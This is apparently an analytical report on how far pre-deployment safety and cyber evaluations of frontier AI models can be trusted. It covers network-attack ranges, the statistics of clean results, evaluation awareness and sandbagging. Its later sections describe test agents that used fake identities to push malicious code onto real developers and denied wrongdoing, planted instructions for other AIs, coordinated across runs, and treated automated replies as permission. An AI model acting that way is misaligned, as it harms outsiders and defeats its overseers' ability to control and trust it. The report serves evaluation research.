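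The successful attacks are limited evidence too. AISI's attacks started with access to the network, and the ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to learn more about defended networks. The range simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network designed with expert security review and without the weak route that AISI had planted in earlier ranges for models to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test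 in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, after an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Help Net Security reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that news stories comparing that time with AISI's five months were comparing the time to pass a test with the time to build one.

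The medians show that a tighter budget could easily have produced failures. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, the limit it used for its harder capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least 6 of its 12 runs. With a one-day time limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least 6 of its 11. At these prices, cost wouldn't stop many attackers. The 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows per task in its narrow suite would cost about $6 at GPT-6.2 Astra's average cost per token. AISI chose that cap to compare models over time, and it is a poor guide to what a criminal could afford.

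AISI describes the result as a conservative estimate, to be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI took this as a sign that the models can probably do more than it had reported. Better scaffolds and larger budgets might also have improved the results.

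AISI is right about the floor, but it applies only to a particular situation. An error in setting up the network gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. In effect, they started from what AISI calls "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The runs therefore don't show that either model could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

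Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it, one Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, which Thesis9 notes gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

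OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and AISI published the Zero Energy results almost three months later, on 1 December. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) dates AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before the model's release and a few days before OpenAI published its system card. News coverage is less clear about when GPT-6 Astra made its attempts. If it made them before September, AISI kept an important finding out of public view for months. If it made them later, customers had the model before AISI had shown that it could do this.

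Neither possibility means that the evaluators had declared GPT-6 Astra harmless. OpenAI was already treating the model's hacking ability as potentially critical before release. But the public evidence for that ability became much stronger after the model went on sale, partly because AISI's earlier ranges had been too easy to show how capable it was.

### When a failure is good evidence

In at least one case, a model probably failed because it lacked the ability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The Last Ones range would take a person 20 hours, or 75 times as long. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens in five runs, and McFadyen and colleagues found that its progress levelled off before the limit, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability rather than run out of computing. An attacker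 may accept far less than 80% reliability, and a better scaffold might have gained the model a few more steps. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't have completed this attack alone with anything like the methods available at the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are weaker evidence. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The number of failed runs also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding, and a model that stopped one step short is more worrying than one that made no progress.

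If a model's scores level off as testers increase one kind of effort, other kinds may still raise them. On HealthBench, larger token budgets added almost nothing, but repeated submissions added 14 points, so the plateau didn't show that the models had reached their limit. To support a claim that a model can't do something, testers need to vary prompts, tools, training and human help as well as tokens, and find that none of them makes much difference.

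A wide margin below the danger level helps for a similar reason, provided the testers have already tried hard. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it can complete half of a set of attacks, and the model completes 5%. That 45-point margin is several times the average gain from larger budgets on any benchmark in the AISI study. But GPT-4 Turbo also started at 5% and reached 71% with better software. A low score after a quick test with basic tools gives little idea of how much higher the model could score.

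A known missing skill can be good evidence too, if an attack can't succeed without it. That is hard to establish, because the model might find another route, learn the skill during the task or get help from a person. Zero Energy shows how experts can misjudge which routes exist. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Two models then reached the goal in every completed run. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because the setup error had opened access that the design didn't include. But AISI's own checks missed the error, and real networks contain such errors too.

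Failing one test also doesn't show that a model will fail against other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges in a suite built on real software and hardware but none of the Elite ones. AISI later found that the same model could get through a hardened network every time. These findings don't contradict each other, because the targets were different, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the Elite result that GPT-6 Astra couldn't handle hardened targets in general.

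How reassuring a failed test is also depends on who the attackers are. If skilled testers train a closed model, remove its refusals and give it a large budget, but still can't get it to do something dangerous, amateurs using the public version probably won't do better for a while. The same result is much weaker evidence that a state would fail with stolen weights, or that an open-weight model would remain harmless when thousands of people can modify it for years.

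OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber ability includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that, given strong preliminary results, it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this threshold. It didn't wait for a test to prove that the model had. Under this standard, an inconclusive test leads to more precautions rather than fewer.

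## How likely a test is to miss a real danger

Evaluators can calculate part of the risk that remains after a test finds no danger. They can use the number of attempts they made to calculate an upper limit on how often the model might fail. They also need to know what share of dangerous models their tests would catch. No government evaluator seems to have published that figure, so worked examples have to use invented ones.

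### What a clean result rules out

Suppose evaluators ask a model for dangerous help 300 times and it refuses every time. It might never comply, or they might have been lucky. If the model complies at a rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper limit:

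p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a test finds no events in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero events in 300 attempts are consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and zero in 12 with a rate of up to about 22%. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, a limit of 10% requires 29 trials with no events, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

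AISI makes far fewer attempts than this on its cyber ranges. Taken alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5's five failed runs on The Last Ones would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of AISI's attempts on the same range. If that is its true success rate, three attempts would all fail 34% of the time, and ten would all fail about 3% of the time. Behaviour tests have the same problem. In one case, AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who made only 12 runs would see none about 36% of the time.

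More runs would help, but long tests are expensive. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and 2,995 runs about $500,000. A government could afford $50,000 for a test of an important model, but perhaps not for every test in its suite.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but testers often write many prompts as variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others like it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, gives a standard correction. A clean result on 520 independent prompts limits the rate to 0.57%. If the prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, they count as only about 274 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 1.1%. By the same reasoning,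 an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the last, has made one attempt.

An attacker can also keep trying. If a trick gets past a model's safeguards 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who makes the same number of attempts still has about a 5% chance of never seeing it work.

### Rare failures and daily use

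Some failures are too rare for a realistic test to find but still happen every day because people use popular models so much. If a hypothetical model fails once in a million uses, evaluators who try 10,000 prompts have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If people use that model 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

The evaluators in this example could honestly report a clean result even if the model failed up to 0.03% of the time, or 30,000 times a day. They would need about three million prompts without a failure to lower that limit to one in a million, or 100 failures a day. Whether 100 failures a day matter depends on what they are, since rude replies are only a nuisance but one complete set of instructions for a weapon might be enough for a disaster.

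Testing each prompt only once makes rare failures even harder to detect, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

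An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes may explain some of the increase. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests by mistake. Olmo's lower figure suggests this judge usually made fewer mistakes than that.

### Test prompts are not a random sample

The limit calculated from a test with no failures applies to the kinds of prompts in the test. It applies to real use only if those prompts are a fair sample of what people will ask. Testers usually have good reasons to pick difficult, adversarial or especially dangerous prompts instead. A model that withstands 300 such prompts may fail much less than 1% of the time in ordinary use, so the calculated limit of 1% would be too high.

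It can also be too low. People may use the model in a language the testers didn't try, connect it to new tools, or attack it with a trick invented after release. If a trick appears nowhere in the test, clean results on other prompts don't show how often it will work, no matter how many prompts were tested. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that they differed considerably. For catastrophic misuse, a comparison with real attacks would be more relevant than this one with ordinary use, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

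OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers took people's conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. They counted how often the new model misbehaved to forecast its behavior after release, and later compared the forecasts with what happened.

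The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test environment and the live product. Overall, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate than that assumption where rates changed substantially.

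Government evaluators don't usually have a company's conversation logs, but Williams and colleagues also tried their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the public data is still useful for common kinds of misbehaviour. Even a perfectly representative sample is a poor way to find catastrophic failures. If such a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million will miss it about 90% of the time.

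Tests may also miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing method, a classic technique, estimates the chance that the next test task will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tasks run. If 1,000 tasks turn up 12 kinds of failure, five of which appear only once, the estimated chance is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid even if testers check it after every task and stop as soon as they like the answer. Ordinary limits become unreliable when testers do this.

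The basic method assumes that testers draw tasks at random from the kind of use they want to predict. An extension allows for a different mix of tasks, provided testers know how it differs. An evaluator can estimate that mix for a coding assistant, but can hardly do so for future terrorists. The limit also ignores how severe a new failure is, so a 0.5% chance of one could mean a 0.5% chance of a deleted file or of something much worse.

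### The remaining risk after a pass

These limits describe how often one model fails. A regulator also wants to know how likely a model is to be dangerous if it has passed a whole evaluation. That depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable models it passes.

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These numbers are invented, and no government tests anywhere near 1,000 models. The evaluators flag 160 of the dangerous models and pass 40. They pass 720 of the 800 acceptable ones. Of the 760 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so the remaining risk after a pass is 5.3%. If the sensitivity were only 50%, 100 dangerous models would pass along with the 720 acceptable ones, and the remaining risk would be 12.2%.

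This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If d is the share of models that are dangerous, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then:

remaining risk = d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)c]

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, as these illustrative figures show for a specificity of 90%:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Remaining risk, sensitivity 50% | Remaining risk, sensitivity 80% | Remaining risk, sensitivity 95% |
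|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 35.7% | 18.2% | 5.3% |

As models become more capable, the share that could do serious harm will probably rise. A test with the same sensitivity would then give less assurance each year. If a fifth of models are dangerous, a test with 80% sensitivity leaves a 5.3% chance that a model that passes is dangerous. If half are dangerous, the test needs 95% sensitivity to reach the same figure.

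In the original example, evaluators also wrongly flag 80 acceptable models, a third of all the models they flag. They could catch more of the dangerous models by acting on weaker signs of danger, but they would then hold up more acceptable ones. How weak a sign should count depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

To measure sensitivity, evaluators need what Kaur calls a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the test fails to flag that model, another model's pass is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur writes that companies routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the full Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, so it could now serve as a control for a shorter or cheaper version.

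One control model isn't enough to measure a test's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models it flags. Even if a test flagged ten different dangerous models, it could still miss up to 26% of similar models, by the zero-event limit. For some dangers, ten suitable models may not exist. Controls also lead evaluators to overestimate sensitivity if they cooperate with testers while the model under test recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

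A skilled attempt to break a model's safeguards can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign is unsuccessful against a model that had a 20% chance of being dangerous, that chance falls to 2.7%. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without a failure to provide as much evidence, if dangerous models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000. A campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones would be much less useful, because an unsuccessful result would barely distinguish between them.

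### What a second evaluator adds

Britain and the United States sometimes test the same model, which gives them two chances to catch a danger. Suppose each evaluator misses 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

If 20% of models are dangerous, as assumed earlier, and each evaluator independently flags 10% of acceptable models, a model that passes both evaluators has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous when their misses are independent and a 3.6% chance when their misses are correlated. With one evaluator, the chance was 5.3%. Adding the second reduces the risk in both cases, but it also raises the share of acceptable models wrongly flagged by at least one evaluator from 10% to 19%.

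Two evaluators' errors are probably correlated. They may use the same public benchmarks or similar software to run the model. The developer may give both the same restricted version, hide the model's reasoning text from them, and give them the same few weeks before launch to test it. Some dangerous abilities are also harder for any evaluator to find.

The model's own behaviour may matter most. Suppose 11% of dangerous models recognise every evaluation and hold back, and each of two evaluators independently misses 10% of the rest. Each then misses about 20% overall and both miss about 12%, which matches the correlated example. With a third evaluator of the same kind, all three would still miss about 11%, and adding more could not bring that below 11%. To catch the models that hold back, evaluators would need a different kind of test, such as examining a model's internal calculations.

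No public study seems to have measured how strongly government evaluators' errors correlate. Without such evidence, *R-BED* recommends using bounds for how often two evaluators miss the same danger, instead of assuming their errors are independent. If each evaluator misses 20% of dangerous models, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. At 20%, they miss the same models and the second evaluator catches nothing new. A cautious regulator should therefore give little weight to a model passing a second evaluation unless the evaluators used substantially different methods or had different access.

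### Forecasting failures from near misses

When a test finds no dangerous answers, evaluators can learn more by measuring how close the model came to giving one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses near misses in a small test to predict failures when the model is used much more widely. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that it draws out the dangerous answer. For example, a prompt might get a refusal 999 times in 1,000 and dangerous help once. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers or, for a specific phrase, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

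The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. They plot the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then fit a straight line through these points and extend it to rarer prompts. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values from many distributions follow the same pattern.

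In an invented test with 1,000 prompts, the tenth most dangerous, about the top 1 in 100, works once in 1,000 tries, or 10^(−3). The most dangerous, the top 1 in 1,000, works once in 100 tries, or 10^(−2). The size of the exponent shrinks from 3 to 2. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same proportion each time prompts become ten times rarer, so the next two values are about 1.33 and 0.89. The worst prompt in 10,000 is therefore forecast to work about 5% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%, although no prompt in the test worked more than 1% of the time.

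Jones and colleagues tried this with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on Claude models that are now old. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

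A factor of ten is a wide margin, roughly the difference between a danger that appears once a week and one that appears daily. But a standard test gives no estimate for failures that didn't occur during testing, so evaluators could use even a rough forecast to decide where to look harder. Most of the results concern the probability of one particular phrase, which is easier to measure than whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key term, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

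The method assumes that test prompts and real-world prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers break this assumption when they adapt their prompts to the model. The researchers also checked forecasts only for use up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line by six orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether it stays straight that far.

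Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail badly on real prompts. They applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the most dangerous prompt was too low. Offensive words are very different from weapons, and the models were fairly small, but it is worrying that these errors all understated the risk.

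They give two reasons the forecast may be too low. The line may curve, so that the risk rises faster than forecast. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that behaves very differently from the rest. Suppose a jailbreak makes up one prompt in 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a million real uses would contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores would all come from ordinary prompts, and a line drawn through them could not predict the jailbreak.

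Angell and colleagues measure rare failures another way. They alter a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then correct mathematically for the change. This let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so evaluators would have to test many versions of each request. The technique requires changing the model's internal state as it runs, so outside evaluators would need much deeper access than developers usually give.

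Both methods work well when a computer can generate and judge thousands of short answers. They would be hard to apply to an attack like Zero Energy, where one run takes many hours. For such dangers, evaluators have only a handful of runs, so they must rely more on skilled elicitation and on models known to have the ability.

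## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Evaluators can generally make a capability test more accurate by putting more skill and computing power into it, but behaviour tests don't improve in the same way. Evaluators have to find out whether a model actually will misbehave, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* puts it, and if they push the model towards the harmful act, they no longer learn what it does unprompted. A test can miss harmful behaviour because the model recognised that it was being tested and acted differently, or because the test lacked the conditions that bring out the behaviour.

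### Awareness, underperformance and missing conditions

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This doesn't invalidate a result if the model acts as it would have otherwise. Sandbagging, or performing below ability, mainly threatens capability tests. An unrealistic test can mislead evaluators even when the model doesn't realise it is being tested. For example, a model might behave well in a hundred short exercises and start cutting corners only ten hours into a job it can't finish.

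A model may do nothing harmful in a simulated office because it recognises the test, or because the test lacks the conditions that would lead it to misbehave. Evaluators can check for evaluation awareness by keeping the task the same and removing signs of a test, such as obviously invented company names. If the model now misbehaves, it probably behaved well before because it recognised the test. They can check for missing conditions by leaving those signs in place and making the task longer, harder or impossible. If the model misbehaves then, the original task was not demanding enough to reveal the misconduct. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because almost any change to a scenario also makes it look more or less like real work.

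A model may be sandbagging if it does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills, or if a little extra training brings out more ability than so little training could teach. Weak elicitation can produce similar gaps, so evaluators would also want to check whether the model's score changes when the apparent consequences of the score change.

Most published measurements concern models' awareness that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run, so a check on an early version may be a poor guide to the finished model, though a single run can't show what training usually does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.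 It warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Developers have begun to attach the same warning to their own results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded the section on alignment, which concerns whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. The company added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

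### The incident of July 2026

The clearest evidence of how models behave outside a simulation came from a capability test that went wrong. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was standard in its cyber testing at the time.

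On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and they stopped every run within about an hour. AISI then reviewed the records and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

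Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing, then swapped in a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accident. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

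AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. It also stressed that no agent had broken out of the test environment, since AISI had provided the internet connection.

The agents deceived people while trying to solve the challenge, though nobody had told them to. AISI's mistakes made this more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge couldn't be solved within the task's limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some other runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and misbehaved anyway. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. With earlier models, it hadn't been clear that this instruction was needed.

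AISI said it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour. In September, Anthropic assessed separate incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems, and it also acknowledged that it had seen no warning of misalignment this severe in its checks before release. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Because Anthropic's earlier tests lacked these conditions, a model could have passed them without recognising that it was being tested.

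The length of a test can matter, because long-running work on a network is hard to reproduce in a day. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview through a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely in-house. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

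AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and no longer allows internet access by default. These changes were necessary, but they make realistic testing harder. The July runs were informative partly because they involved real people and websites, and no responsible evaluator would repeat them.

### The October investigation

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model had simply misread its situation, better evidence should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the attack in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 23 October 2026).

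On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the outside world's responses. In separate copies of the situation, they asked the model whether going ahead would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

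After about four additions of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary prohibiting the attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Three failures are too many for such a plain instruction, though developers would normally put it in the main prompt, where it might work better.

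An evaluator who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have received sensible answers and predicted the wrong behaviour. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and behaviour clearly differed in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

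Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers commonly use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used them less, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

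The replays were themselves simulations, so a model that recognised this could have carried on, knowing that nobody would be hurt, whatever the summary said about real people. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. This is less of a concern for Mythos 5, which usually said when asked that the harm would be real. It also acted this way on the real internet in July, when one of its agents wrote that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the test.

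### A hundred invented scenarios

To see whether the July attack was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In each, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often eight models targeted outsiders instead.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason its reasoning gave when it held back |
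|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to. In the replays, where Mythos 5 had already prepared the attack, GPT-5.5 frequently went ahead. Its zero in the 100 scenarios was therefore due in good part to its limited ability. A more capable successor with the same inclinations could do much worse, and a regulator looking only at the score would have no warning.

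Scores also depend heavily on who builds the test. Anthropic's test reconstructed an earlier incident and set a challenge with no permitted solution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 roughly 80%. The two teams counted somewhat different acts, but that can hardly explain the gap between AISI's 1% and Anthropic's 30%. Perhaps the impossible task prompted harmful actions that AISI's scenarios didn't. Both teams found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models tested.

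### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's report. Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5 had acted outside the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, and noted that AISI had disabled the safeguards that accompany the company's general-release models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

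According to the Indian Express, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may well be true of the monitors that watch an agent as it works, which reliably caught similar conduct when Anthropic tested them in September. But Anthropic also found that another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's earlier incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

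XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models did better. The models may have improved through training or become better at noticing tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs, and named that purpose 45% of the time when AISI asked afterwards. Anthropic's more recent models recognised the purpose much more often. In the replays, AISI found that Opus 5.5 generally didn't attack when it suspected an alignment test. AISI therefore won't say with confidence that the improvement is real.

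Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. In September it reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. Because the company changed the training and watched the result, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between finished models. But a model might recognise that evaluation as a test too. Both explanations could be partly right. For now, Opus 5.5's zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour than a zero from a model that had shown no sign of noticing the test.

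### GPT-6 Astra before release

AISI had already faced the opposite difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which misbehaved in a simulation and often described it as a simulation. In the simulated test before Astra's release, GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). (AISI's October figures, 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol, are slightly higher because they count attempts to deliver malicious code.) Astra's actions included posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

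AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. The two older models never asked. The 29.2% partly reflects the lack of a person to answer these requests, since someone who said "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

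AISI said the main limitation of its results was simulation awareness, meaning that a model recognises its surroundings are artificial. It concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would attempt such things outside a simulation. The October analysis shows why AISI was cautious, since Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models.

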